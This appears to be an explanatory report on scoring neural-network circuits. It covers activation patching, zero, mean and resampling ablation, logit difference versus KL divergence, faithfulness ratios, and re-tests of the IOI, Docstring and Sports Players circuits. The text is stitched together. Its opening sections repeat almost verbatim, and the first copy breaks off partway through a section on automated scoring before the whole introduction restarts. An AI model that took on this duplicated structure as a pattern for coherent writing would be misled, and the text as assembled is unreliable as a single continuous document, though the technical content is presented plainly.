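# Automated scores for judging neural circuits and their descriptions

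## What a circuit is and what the scores are meant to tell

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that, according to the researchers who found it, produces one of the network's behaviours, such as choosing the right name to end a sentence. The search for circuits belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how a trained network computes its output. A claim about a circuit can be wrong because the network doesn't rely on the circuit for that behaviour, or because the researchers misread what its parts do. Researchers have devised scores for both kinds of error, and software now computes most of these scores with little human review.

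### The network as a graph

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words). To predict the next token, it gives every token in its vocabulary a score called a logit, and the softmax function turns these logits into probabilities.

Between input and output, the transformer keeps one long vector of numbers for each position in the text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treated this vector as a shared channel, the residual stream, which every part of the network reads from and writes to. Two kinds of parts do the writing. An attention head moves information between positions: at each position it puts weights on the current and earlier positions ("attends" to them) and copies over a mix in which the heavily weighted ones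 dominate. An MLP block (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time and transforms what it reads there. Both add their output to whatever the stream already holds, so the stream after layer $\ell$ is a plain sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\big)$$

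Here $h_0$ encodes the input tokens, $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is the combined output of the heads in layer $k$, and $h'_k$ is the stream just after those heads have written to it. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.)

Because of this sum, a head in a late layer reads the output of every head and MLP block in all earlier layers, not only the layer just below. So it is natural to draw a transformer as a graph, with one node for each part and an edge from each part to every later part that reads its output. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has only 12 layers of 12 heads, yet Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, count about 32,000 edges in it. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that someone claims produces a given behaviour.

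Researchers choose how finely to divide the network into nodes. A node can be a whole MLP block, an attention head, or a single neuron, which is one number in the hidden layer of an MLP block. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers often work with learned features instead. A learned feature is one unit of a sparse dictionary, a second network that researchers train on the first network's activations, which are the values its parts output on a given input. One kind of dictionary, the sparse autoencoder, learns to rebuild an activation vector from a few active units out of a very large set. Another, the transcoder, uses the same sort of sparse units to learn to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input. A "component" is any head, MLP block, neuron or learned feature that receives a score.

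### A running example

Most of the ideas are easiest to see on one task, indirect object identification (IOI). GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, generated sentences like this one from 15 templates with random names, places and items. They traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads, which make up 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position.

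Their account follows a procedure that a person could carry out: list the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) use this information to make the name mover heads attend less to John. The name mover heads then attend to the remaining name and copy it to the output. Four more classes of heads complete the circuit. Two of them, the previous token heads and the induction heads, serve much the same function as the duplicate token heads through a different mechanism. Negative name movers make the right answer less likely, and backup name movers take over when the regular ones fail.

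Researchers keep returning to IOI and GPT-2 small, although the task is a toy and the model is tiny by current standards. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives the reasons: the right answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, the model fails on some prompts, and there is earlier work to compare against.

### Patching and ablation

To find out whether a component matters, researchers change its activation and watch the output. The standard technique is activation patching, for which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a recipe. Take a clean prompt, which shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which differs from it in some chosen respect. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the activations. Run it on the clean prompt, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved value. Then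 compare the output with that of the untouched clean run, and repeat for the next component. If $M$ is some measure of performance, the effect of patching a set of components $S$ on input $x$ is

$$s_S(x) = M(\text{normal run on } x) - M(\text{run on } x \text{ with } S \text{ patched})$$

Path patching applies the same operation to a single edge, so the overwritten value reaches only one chosen downstream component and every other component still receives the original.

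The corrupted prompt determines which components patching can find. If the second clause is changed to "Mary gave a drink to", the right answer becomes John, and patching finds components that track which name is the subject. If it is changed to "Alice gave a drink to", no name occurs twice, and patching finds components that detect a repeated name. A component that does the same thing on the original and corrupted prompts will show no effect, however much the model depends on it.

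Patching can also go from the clean run into the corrupted one, to see which components restore the behaviour. The two directions can disagree. If the behaviour needs both A and B, corrupting either one breaks it, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either A or B is enough, restoring either one works, but corrupting only one has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore interpret corrupting components as a test of what is necessary and restoring them as a test of what is sufficient.

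Ablation removes a component's contribution. Since a component always outputs something, the researcher has to choose a replacement for that output, and there are three common choices.

Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. It needs no second prompt, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the average output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with it.

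Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over many inputs. This erases whatever varies between the inputs and keeps whatever they share. Averaged over many sentences, a name mover's output still carries the information that a name comes next, but no longer which name. Every IOI sentence repeats a name, so an average over IOI sentences would preserve the information about repetition that the circuit uses. Wang and colleagues therefore averaged over sentences with three unrelated names instead.

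Resampling ablation replaces the component's value with its value on one other input, as in the clean-run patching described above. Its advantage is that the network really produces this value, which may not be true of an average. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, point out that if a component's activations lie on a circle, their mean lies at the centre, where no input puts them. A drop in performance might then only reflect that the value is one the network never produces. Conmy and colleagues also mention this worry, but say they prefer resampling because more interpretability projects have used it. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend corrupted prompts that resemble the clean ones.

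### What to measure at the output

The usual measure for IOI is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one:

$$\mathrm{LD} = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})$$

Across 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for Mary over John. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases.

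Logits work better than probabilities here because components add to the residual stream, and their contributions roughly add up in the logit difference. A component that always lowers the logit of a repeated name by 1 therefore gets the same score whatever the other components do. Its effect on the probability would depend on the starting probability. Heimersheim and Nanda note that a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40.

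However, the logit difference compares only two tokens. The mean probability of the right name was only 49%, so about half the probability went to other tokens. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports roughly 80% accuracy for the same model on the task, presumably because a third word sometimes beats both names. A patch can also raise the logit difference by damaging the model. On a corrupted prompt where John is ahead, any damage that flattens the model's output shrinks John's lead, which looks like progress towards Mary. Heimersheim and Nanda advise checking the two logits separately.

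The main alternative compares the whole output. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the full model's next-token probabilities $P$ and the altered model's probabilities $Q$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{t} P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

with the sum running over every token $t$ in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two agree exactly and grows as they part. This helps with components like the negative name movers. A circuit that leaves them out can beat the full model on logit difference and look better than perfect, whereas KL divergence penalises a departure in either direction. The price is that it also penalises changes that have nothing to do with Mary or John. Neither measure wins everywhere. Conmy and colleagues built an algorithm, ACDC, that removes an edge whenever the removal raises the KL divergence by less than a set threshold. On IOI it recovered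 the known circuit less well when they gave it the logit difference to work with, but on a task about completing Python documentation it did well with that task's own measure.

### A real circuit and a well described one

Patching and ablation are interventions that test whether the model relies on a circuit. To test whether their account of the parts is right, researchers need to check separately whether it predicts what a component will do on inputs, or under interventions, that played no role in writing it. The account may be a hypothesis about what the whole circuit computes, step by step, or a short description of what one component responds to or does. People often treat the two tests as one, because a plausible account of a component makes it seem important and a large ablation effect makes the account seem true. Barez and colleagues complain that current practice rewards explanations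 for being persuasive, with less attention to whether they are faithful to the model.

The S-inhibition heads show how a real part of a circuit can be described wrongly. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces an account of the IOI circuit written by GPT-5, in which these heads "actively suppress" the logit of the subject's name at the final position. This describes the end result fairly but gets the mechanism wrong. If the heads acted on that logit directly, patching only their direct path to the output should greatly reduce the logit difference. Wang and colleagues had run this test on every head, and the large effects came from five heads in later layers, none of which was an S-inhibition head. When they patched the path from the S-inhibition heads into the part of the name movers that determines where they attend, attention shifted back towards the subject's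 name and the logit difference fell. Ablating the S-inhibition heads as a whole could not have distinguished the two accounts, since both imply that the behaviour would suffer.

Now take a component that raises the logits of names wherever the next word is likely to be a name. Heimersheim and Nanda mention such an "is the next token a name?" circuit. One could describe it in a sentence and predict its activations very well, and it would still contribute nothing to the choice of Mary over John, because it lifts both equally. (Had someone defined the behaviour as "gives Mary a high probability", the same component would count. Relevance depends on the behaviour under study.)

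The induction heads are a harder case because their description is accurate but misleading. Induction heads are usually described as finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and promoting the token that came after it. The induction heads in the IOI circuit do this on repeated sequences of random tokens. Inside the circuit, however, their output appears to indicate where John first occurred. When Wang and colleagues patched the induction and duplicate token heads together, changing the position information reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect.

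### Why software does the scoring, and in what order

Checking 26 heads in this way took a team perhaps months of judgement, which is more work than anyone can repeat for each new behaviour and model. Conmy and colleagues name manual inspection as a major obstacle to scaling up the field.

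## What a circuit is and what the scores are meant to tell

A circuit is a small part of a neural network that, according to the researchers who found it, produces one particular behaviour, such as choosing the right name to end a sentence. Finding circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, which studies how a trained network computes its output. A claim about a circuit can be wrong because the network doesn't rely on those parts or because the researchers misread what the parts do. Researchers have devised scores for both kinds of error, and software now computes most of them with little human review.

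### The network as a graph

Nearly all of this work concerns transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and scores every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next token. These scores are called logits, and the softmax function turns them into probabilities.

Between input and output, the transformer keeps one long vector of numbers for each position in the text. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, treated this vector as a shared channel, the residual stream, which every part of the network reads from and writes to. Two kinds of parts do the writing. An attention head moves information between positions: at each position it puts weights on the current and earlier positions ("attends" to them) and copies over a mix in which the heavily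 weighted ones dominate. An MLP block (multilayer perceptron) works on one position at a time and transforms what it reads there. Both add their output to whatever the stream already holds, so the stream after layer $\ell$ is a plain sum, which Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write as

$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell}\big(\mathrm{Attn}_k(h_{k-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_k(h'_k)\big)$$

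Here $h_0$ encodes the input tokens, $\mathrm{Attn}_k$ is the combined output of the heads in layer $k$, and $h'_k$ is the stream just after those heads have written to it. (The formula leaves out a rescaling step.)

Because of this sum, a head in a late layer reads the output of every head and MLP block in all the layers before it, not only the layer just below. A transformer is therefore naturally drawn as a graph, with one node for each part and an edge from each part to every later part that reads its output. GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, has only 12 layers of 12 heads, yet Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, count about 32,000 edges in it. A circuit is a subset of these nodes and edges that someone claims produces a given behaviour.

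Researchers choose how finely to divide the network into nodes. A node can be a whole MLP block, an attention head, or a single neuron, which is one number in the hidden layer of an MLP block. Many neurons respond to several unrelated concepts, so researchers often work with learned features instead. A learned feature is one unit of a sparse dictionary, a second network that researchers train on the activations of the first. An activation is the value that a part of the network outputs on a given input. One kind of dictionary, the sparse autoencoder, learns to rebuild an activation vector from a few active units out of a very large set. Another, the transcoder, learns to reproduce an MLP block's output from its input, also using only a few active units. In this report, "component" means any head, MLP block, neuron or learned feature that receives a score.

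### A running example

Most of the ideas are easiest to see on one task, indirect object identification (IOI). GPT-2 small completes the sentence "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", the indirect object. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) generated sentences like this one from 15 templates with random names, places and items, and traced the behaviour to 26 attention heads. Their circuit includes 1.1% of all pairs of a head and a token position.

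Their account follows a procedure a person could carry out: list the names, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. Duplicate token heads detect that "John" has occurred before. S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) use this signal to reduce the next group's attention to John. That group, the name mover heads, attends to the remaining name and copies it to the output. The circuit has four other classes of head. Previous token heads and induction heads together do much the same job as the duplicate token heads in a different way. Negative name movers make the right answer less likely, and backup name movers take over when someone knocks out the regular ones.

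Researchers keep using IOI and GPT-2 small, although IOI is a toy task and GPT-2 small is tiny by current standards. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives the reasons: the right answer is a single token, the templates vary in controlled ways, the model fails on some prompts, and there is a literature to compare against.

### Patching and ablation

To find out whether a component matters, researchers change its activation and watch the output. The standard technique is activation patching, for which Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, give a recipe. Take a clean prompt, which shows the behaviour, and a corrupted prompt, which differs from it in some chosen respect. Run the model on the corrupted prompt and save the activations. Run it on the clean prompt, but overwrite one component's activation with the saved value. Then compare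 the output with that of the untouched clean run, and repeat for the next component. If $M$ is some measure of performance, the effect of patching a set of components $S$ on input $x$ is

$$s_S(x) = M(\text{normal run on } x) - M(\text{run on } x \text{ with } S \text{ patched})$$

Path patching applies the same operation to a single edge, so only one chosen downstream component receives the overwritten value, and every other component still receives the original.

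The components that patching can find depend on the choice of corrupted prompt. If the second clause is changed to "Mary gave a drink to", the right answer becomes John, and patching identifies components that track which name is the subject. If it is changed to "Alice gave a drink to", no name occurs twice, and patching identifies components that detect the repetition. A component that does the same thing on the original and corrupted prompts will show no effect, however much the model depends on it.

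Patching can also go in the other direction, from the clean run into the corrupted one, to see which components restore the behaviour. The two directions can give different results. If the output needs both components A and B, corrupting either one breaks the behaviour, but restoring only one does not bring it back. If either A or B is enough, restoring one brings the behaviour back, but corrupting only one has no effect. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore treat corruption as a test of which components are necessary and restoration as a test of which are sufficient.

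Ablation means removing a component's contribution. Later components always receive some value as input, so the researcher has to choose what value to substitute, and there are three common choices.

Zero ablation sets the activation to zero. It needs no second prompt, but zero is an arbitrary value, and later components may depend on the average output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues got noisy results with it.

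Mean ablation replaces the component's output with its average over many inputs. This erases whatever varies between the inputs and keeps whatever they share. A name mover's average output over many sentences still carries the information that a name comes next, but not which name. In every IOI sentence some name occurs twice, so an average over IOI sentences would preserve the repetition that the circuit uses as a clue. Wang and colleagues instead averaged over sentences with three unrelated names.

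Resampling ablation replaces the component's value with its value on one other input, usually a corrupted prompt. Its advantage is that the network actually produces that value, whereas it may never produce an average. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* that if a component's activations lie on a circle, their mean lies at the centre, where no input puts them. Substituting that mean might lower performance only because the value is unusual. Conmy and colleagues also mention this worry, but they say they prefer resampling because more interpretability projects have used it. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, recommend corrupted prompts that resemble the clean ones.

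### What to measure at the output

The usual measure for IOI is the logit difference, the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one:

$$\mathrm{LD} = \text{logit}(\text{Mary}) - \text{logit}(\text{John})$$

Across 100,000 sentences, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1 for the right name over the wrong one. The right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of cases.

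Logits suit the purpose better than probabilities because components add to the residual stream, and these additions change the logit difference by roughly adding to it. A component that always lowers a repeated name's logit by 1 gets the same credit whatever the other components do. But Heimersheim and Nanda note that a component adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability.

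However, the logit difference compares only two tokens. The mean probability of the right name was only 49%, so about half the probability went to other tokens. (*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* reports that the same model's accuracy on the task is roughly 80%, presumably because a third word sometimes beats both names.) A patch can also raise the difference by damaging the model. On a corrupted prompt where John is ahead, any damage that flattens the model's output lowers John's logit, which looks like progress towards Mary. Checking the two logits separately reveals the problem.

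The main alternative compares the whole output. The Kullback-Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, between the full model's next-token probabilities $P$ and the altered model's probabilities $Q$ is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_{t} P(t)\,\ln\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)}$$

with the sum running over every token $t$ in the vocabulary. It is zero when the two agree exactly and grows as they part. This helps with components like the negative name movers. A circuit that leaves them out can beat the full model on logit difference and look better than perfect, whereas KL divergence penalises a departure in either direction. The price is that it also penalises changes that have nothing to do with Mary or John.

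Neither measure works better on every task. Conmy and colleagues' algorithm, ACDC, removes an edge if doing so raises the KL divergence by less than a set threshold. On IOI, it recovered the known circuit less well when it used the logit difference instead, but on a task of completing Python documentation, it did well with that task's own measure.

### A real circuit and a well described one

Researchers use interventions such as patching and ablation to test whether a model relies on a circuit. Whether their account of the circuit's parts is right is a separate question. A correct account should let them predict what a component will do on inputs, or under interventions, that they didn't use to write it. The account may be a hypothesis about what the whole circuit computes, step by step, or a short description of what one component responds to or does. The two questions are easy to confuse,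 because a plausible account of a component makes it seem important, and a large ablation effect makes the account seem true. Barez and colleagues complain that current practice rewards explanations more for being persuasive than for being faithful to the model.

The S-inhibition heads show how a real part of a circuit can be badly described. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) reproduces GPT-5's account of the IOI circuit, in which these heads "actively suppress" the logit of the subject's name at the final position. This gets the end result roughly right but the mechanism wrong. If the heads acted on that logit directly, patching only their direct path to the output should greatly reduce the logit difference. Wang and colleagues had run this test on every head, and the large effects came from five heads in later layers, none of them an S-inhibition head. When they instead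 patched the path from the S-inhibition heads into the part of the name movers that decides where to attend, the name movers attended more to the subject's name and the logit difference fell. Ablating the S-inhibition heads could not have distinguished the two accounts, since the behaviour would suffer under either.

Now take a component that raises the logits of names wherever the next word is likely to be a name. Heimersheim and Nanda mention such an "is the next token a name?" circuit. One could describe it in a sentence and perhaps predict its activations very well, and it would still contribute nothing to the choice of Mary over John, because it lifts both equally. (Had someone defined the behaviour as "gives Mary a high probability", the same component would count. Relevance depends on the behaviour under study.)

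Induction heads are usually described as finding an earlier occurrence of the current token and promoting whatever came after it. The induction heads in the IOI circuit do this on repeated sequences of random tokens, but the description is misleading about their role in the circuit, where their output appears to serve as a pointer to where John first occurred. Wang and colleagues patched the induction and duplicate token heads together. Altering the position information reduced the logit difference by at least 88% as much as patching the S-inhibition heads did. Changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8% of the effect of patching the S-inhibition heads.

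### Why software does the scoring, and in what order

Wang and colleagues designed such experiments by hand for 26 heads in a small model. Conmy and colleagues call manual inspection a major obstacle to doing the same for larger models and more behaviours. There can be too many edges and features for anyone to check by eye. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) uses graphs with about 10,000 edges for one model and 81,000 for another, and sparse autoencoders can yield millions of learned features, each needing a description.

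Someone who has to judge a claimed circuit would do well to settle whether the model relies on it before asking what its parts mean, since an account of parts that the model does not use explains nothing about the behaviour. That suggests this order:

1. Fix the behaviour, the prompts, the kind of ablation and the output measure before looking at any score, because each of them can change the result.
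2. Ablate everything outside the circuit and see how closely the remainder reproduces the full model (faithfulness).
3. Ablate the circuit and keep the rest, to see whether the behaviour fails (necessity). Then look for parts that the circuit lacks (completeness) and parts that it could spare (minimality).
4. Put random circuits of the same size through the same tests, and repeat the search to see whether it returns the same circuit.
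5. Try the scores on networks whose mechanism is already known.
6. Test the hypothesis about what the circuit computes, by swapping activations that it treats as interchangeable and checking that the output stays put.
7. Score each component's description by how well it predicts the component's activations or effects, and check that a wrong description scores worse.
8. Only then compare the numbers between models or training methods.

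## Measuring how well the circuit reproduces the model

Researchers usually measure faithfulness first. They fix a task and a set of prompts and record the full model's outputs. They then rerun the prompts while ablating everything outside the circuit, so that only the circuit responds to the prompt, and compare the two sets of outputs. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition* (Hsu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) defines $C(x)$ as the output of circuit $C$ on prompt $x$ when everything else is ablated. The notation is a little misleading because the ablated parts still send replacement values downstream, and the score depends on what those values are.

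### The score and its baseline

Let $m$ be the output measure, say the logit difference averaged over the prompts. Write $m(M)$ for the full model, $m(C)$ for the model with everything outside the circuit ablated, and $m(\varnothing)$ for the model with everything ablated, which serves as the baseline. The usual score is

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

A circuit that does no better than the fully ablated model scores 0, and one that matches the full model scores 1. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) prefer this ratio to a plain difference because it gives 0 and 1 fixed meanings. The score can fall outside this range. For example, a circuit that favours the right answer more strongly than the full model does scores above 1.

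Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 3.0, the circuit 2.5 and the fully ablated model 0.2. Then

$$f(C) = \frac{2.5 - 0.2}{3.0 - 0.2} = 0.82$$

With a baseline of −1.0, the circuit's score rises to $3.5/4.0 = 0.875$, although neither its output nor the model's has changed. Negative baselines can easily arise when the replacement values come from a corrupted prompt with its own right answer. The fully ablated model then answers the corrupted prompt, so its logit difference favours the wrong token for the original prompt. In practice, a different kind of ablation would change the circuit's output as well as the baseline. For IOI, Wang and colleagues used no baseline and divided the circuit's logit difference by the model's, which gives 0.83 here.

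The absolute error, $|m(M) - m(C)|$, does not use the baseline. It is 0.5 in the example, and it is the same whether a circuit overshoots or falls short by a given amount. But it is measured in logits, which makes it awkward for comparing tasks. An error of half a logit is small if the model's logit difference is 10 and large if it is 1.

A third version uses the KL divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities:

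$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(M(x)\,\|\,C(x,\tilde{x})\big)$$

Here $\tilde{x}$ is the corrupted prompt that supplies the replacement values. When the model is nearly certain of one token, a divergence of $k$ means that the circuit gives that token a probability of about $e^{-k}$. This is about 61% for a divergence of 0.5 and less than 1% for a divergence of 5.

### Errors that cancel

A circuit can match the full model's average logit difference while being wrong on every prompt. Suppose the model's logit difference is 2 on each of two prompts, while the circuit's is 4 on the first and 0 on the second. The circuit is off by 2 on each prompt, and on the second it gives both names the same logit. But its average is also 2, so with a baseline of zero it recovers 100% of the model's behaviour. The absolute difference between the two averages is 0, which hides the errors too. To detect them, one has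 to take the absolute error on each prompt and then average, which gives 2.

The order of averaging and dividing also affects ratio scores. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, point out that Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences over all prompts before dividing. When Miller and colleagues instead computed a percentage for each prompt and averaged the percentages, the IOI circuit scored substantially higher. But if the full model barely prefers Mary, with a difference of 0.01, and the circuit has a difference of 1, that one prompt scores 10,000%. Some IOI prompts scored in the tens of thousands of percent. A few such prompts can dominate the average of ratios, while the ratio of averages hides errors that cancel. Showing the distribution of per-prompt errors in logits avoids both problems.

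Using more prompts doesn't prevent errors in opposite directions from canceling out in an average. Hsu and colleagues found that 10 to 100 samples were typically enough for stable results, but an average can be stable even when the individual errors are large. They also report circuits with a faithfulness of exactly 1 on three tasks and describe these as perfectly replicating the model. A score of 1 does not by itself justify that description if it comes from averages.

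### Choices that change the score

Miller and colleagues list six decisions that anyone testing a circuit by ablation has to make: how finely to divide the network; whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths; which replacement value to use; which token positions to ablate; whether to destroy the clean signal or restore it; and whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else. They compared seven earlier studies and found that no two had made the same six choices.

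To measure faithfulness, researchers normally run the model on the clean prompt and ablate everything outside the circuit. They can also run it on the corrupted prompt and restore the circuit's clean activations. Both methods test whether the circuit is enough to produce the behaviour. In the second, however, each restored activation reaches every later component that reads it, including components that the circuit does not connect it to.

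**Nodes or edges.** The same leak occurs in the first version if one ablates only whole components. *Source-level evaluation* keeps every outgoing connection of each selected component, whereas *edge-level evaluation* keeps only the connections that the search selected. For example, the IOI circuit has no edge from the previous token heads to the name mover heads, but source-level evaluation keeps that connection because both groups are in the circuit.

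Edge-level evaluation applies path patching to every edge outside the circuit at once. The input to a component $Y$ is a sum that includes the contribution of an earlier component $X$, so one can patch the edge between them by replacing $X$'s contribution on the clean prompt with its contribution on the corrupted prompt, only in $Y$'s input.

Source-level evaluation is appropriate when someone claims only that certain heads matter. It can inflate the score for a wiring diagram because it tests a larger circuit than the diagram shows.

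**The replacement value.** Zero ablation removes even the part of an activation that is the same on every prompt, whereas mean ablation and resampling keep it. Resampling also inserts content from one other prompt, which can push the model towards a specific wrong answer. Mean ablation mostly avoids this by averaging over many prompts. But many discovery methods use resampling in their search, so it is the natural choice for testing what those methods found.

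**Token positions.** Wang and colleagues claimed that certain heads matter and stated where in the sentence each one acts. Testing the stated positions requires ablating each head at every other position. This is practical when all prompts follow a template, because a description like "the second occurrence of John" then identifies the same position in every prompt, but it is much less practical for ordinary text.

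Accuracy is an easy output measure to understand, but it is coarse, since a circuit can be right as often as the model but on different prompts. Logit difference compares only the candidate answers, so it suits a researcher who wants to explain why the model picks Mary over John. KL divergence also penalises the circuit for changing the probability of other words, such as "the", which matters if the circuit is meant to replace the model.

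### Three published circuits tested again

To see how much these choices matter, Miller and colleagues took three published circuits and varied the test.

Using mean ablation of nodes at specific token positions, Wang and colleagues originally found that the IOI circuit recovered 87% of the full model's logit difference. Ablating edges instead of nodes raised the median to well over 100%, which is a worse match because the isolated circuit then prefers the right name much more strongly than GPT-2 small does. This is the most troubling of the results, since the IOI circuit consists of edges at specific positions. Presumably some of the edges that node ablation had kept were holding the preference down.

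The other variations also changed the IOI score. Resampling gave lower scores than mean ablation, though the difference was significant only for nodes ($p = 10^{-5}$), not for edges. Ablating at every token position, regardless of the positions in the circuit, also lowered the scores. When John is the giver, the score was higher for sentences that begin "John and Mary" than for those that begin "Mary and John". The score also rose steadily with the number of prompts used to compute the mean. Wang and colleagues had used around seven per template, and a mean over so few prompts probably still retains some information about particular names.

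Even with all of these choices fixed, scores varied between prompts, with an interquartile range (the spread of the middle half) of up to 50 percentage points. Miller and colleagues conclude that the circuit does the task faithfully on average but not on many individual prompts, and suggest that a good circuit's scores should have a low variance as well as a good mean.

The Docstring circuit sits in a four-layer transformer that has attention heads but no MLP blocks. The model sees a Python function with a half-finished description of its parameters and has to name the next one. In the original test, which resampled nodes at all positions, the circuit was right on 58% of prompts and the full model on 56%. Edge-level resampling would have given its discoverers much less confidence in it, and edge-level mean ablation more. Respecting the token positions that they had specified lowered the score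 sharply, which suggests that the circuit's heads do important work at positions the published account leaves out. (For IOI, ignoring the positions had lowered the score. There is no general rule about which choice is the harsher one.)

The Sports Players circuit is part of Pythia 2.8B, an open language model. Given a prompt such as "Phil Simms plays the sport of", the model has to choose between football, baseball and basketball. When Miller and colleagues mean-ablated the whole model, it was right about 33% of the time, as expected from guessing. When they resampled the whole model, accuracy fell to 0%, because the corrupted prompt always named a player of a different sport and the model answered for that player. The circuit also scored 0% under resampling, but did much better under mean ablation. These results show how much the baseline can change with the kind of ablation. They don't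 refute the circuit's discoverers, who only wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact.

Miller and colleagues argue from these cases that the ablation partly defines the task, so a set of prompts alone does not determine a best circuit. Their clearest example is a tiny transformer whose weights a compiler wrote from a known program. At each position, the program outputs the proportion of characters so far that are "x". One edge, from the input to an attention head, carries only information about position, which is the same for every input. Zero ablation destroys this information and breaks the output, so by that test the edge belongs in the circuit. Under resampling the edge does not belong, because the information is replaced with an identical copy and the output stays the same.

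Conmy and colleagues had tested three discovery methods on this network and another compiled one, and none fully recovered the circuits. Their answer key listed the edges needed under zero ablation, but the methods searched with resampling or an approximation to it. Miller and colleagues changed the key to the edges needed under resampling and adapted two of the methods to score edges. All three methods then recovered the circuits perfectly.

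For IOI, the corresponding decision is whether the circuit should include whatever tells the model that a name comes next. Zero ablation forces it in, and an average over IOI-like sentences leaves it out. (An average over ordinary web text would presumably force it in as well. What counts is which prompts go into the average.)

Some of the variation is to be expected, because different ablations answer different questions. If a claim is about edges at certain positions, the right test ablates edges and distinguishes between positions. Miller and colleagues make this point too, but they see no choice of replacement value that is correct in general. A score such as "87% faithful" is therefore incomplete without the method used to measure it, and scores from two studies with different ablations cannot be compared.

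### The worst inputs

Because the errors vary so much between prompts, it makes sense to look at the largest ones, as uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (2024) do in *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*. They tested the IOI and Docstring circuits, as well as the Greater-than circuit in GPT-2 small, which completes sentences like "The dispute lasted from the year 1694 to 16" with a number above 94. For each circuit, they drew 1,000 clean and 1,000 corrupted prompts and computed the KL divergence for all one million pairs of a clean and a corrupted prompt.

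These pairs are a harsher test than the ones researchers used to find the circuits. In the original IOI data, the corrupted sentence kept the place and object of the clean one and changed only the names. The test was therefore repeated with pairs matched this way.

| Circuit | Mean KL, any pair | Largest KL, any pair | Mean KL, matched pairs | Largest KL, matched pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 14.64 | 0.59 | 8.83 |
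| Docstring | 3.91 | 12.07 | 1.38 | 9.97 |
| Greater-than | 2.09 | 5.31 | 0.08 | 0.60 |

In the worst IOI case, the prompt is "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The full model strongly predicts "Tiffany". The circuit, run with replacement values from a sentence about Samuel, Adam and Daniel in a garden, predicts "them", and "Tiffany" is not among its top three tokens.

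It is debatable how much the results on unmatched pairs should count against a circuit. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso defend using these pairs because Wang and colleagues' explanation includes neither the place nor the object, so swapping them should make no difference. That seems a fair test of the explanation. But the mean divergence for IOI is almost nine times as high with unmatched pairs, so most of the divergence comes from replacing information that the circuit's discoverers deliberately held fixed. Someone who claims only to have found how the model chooses between two names, given the rest of the sentence, could reasonably object to this test.

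The Docstring failures are harder to dismiss. Seven of the ten worst pairs used the same corrupted function, which had a parameter called `file`, and the circuit tended to output `file` even though the clean prompt contained no such parameter. The push towards `file` must have come from parts of the model outside the circuit. Those parts presumably also push the output towards the right parameter in an ordinary run, in which case the circuit leaves out parts that help with the task.

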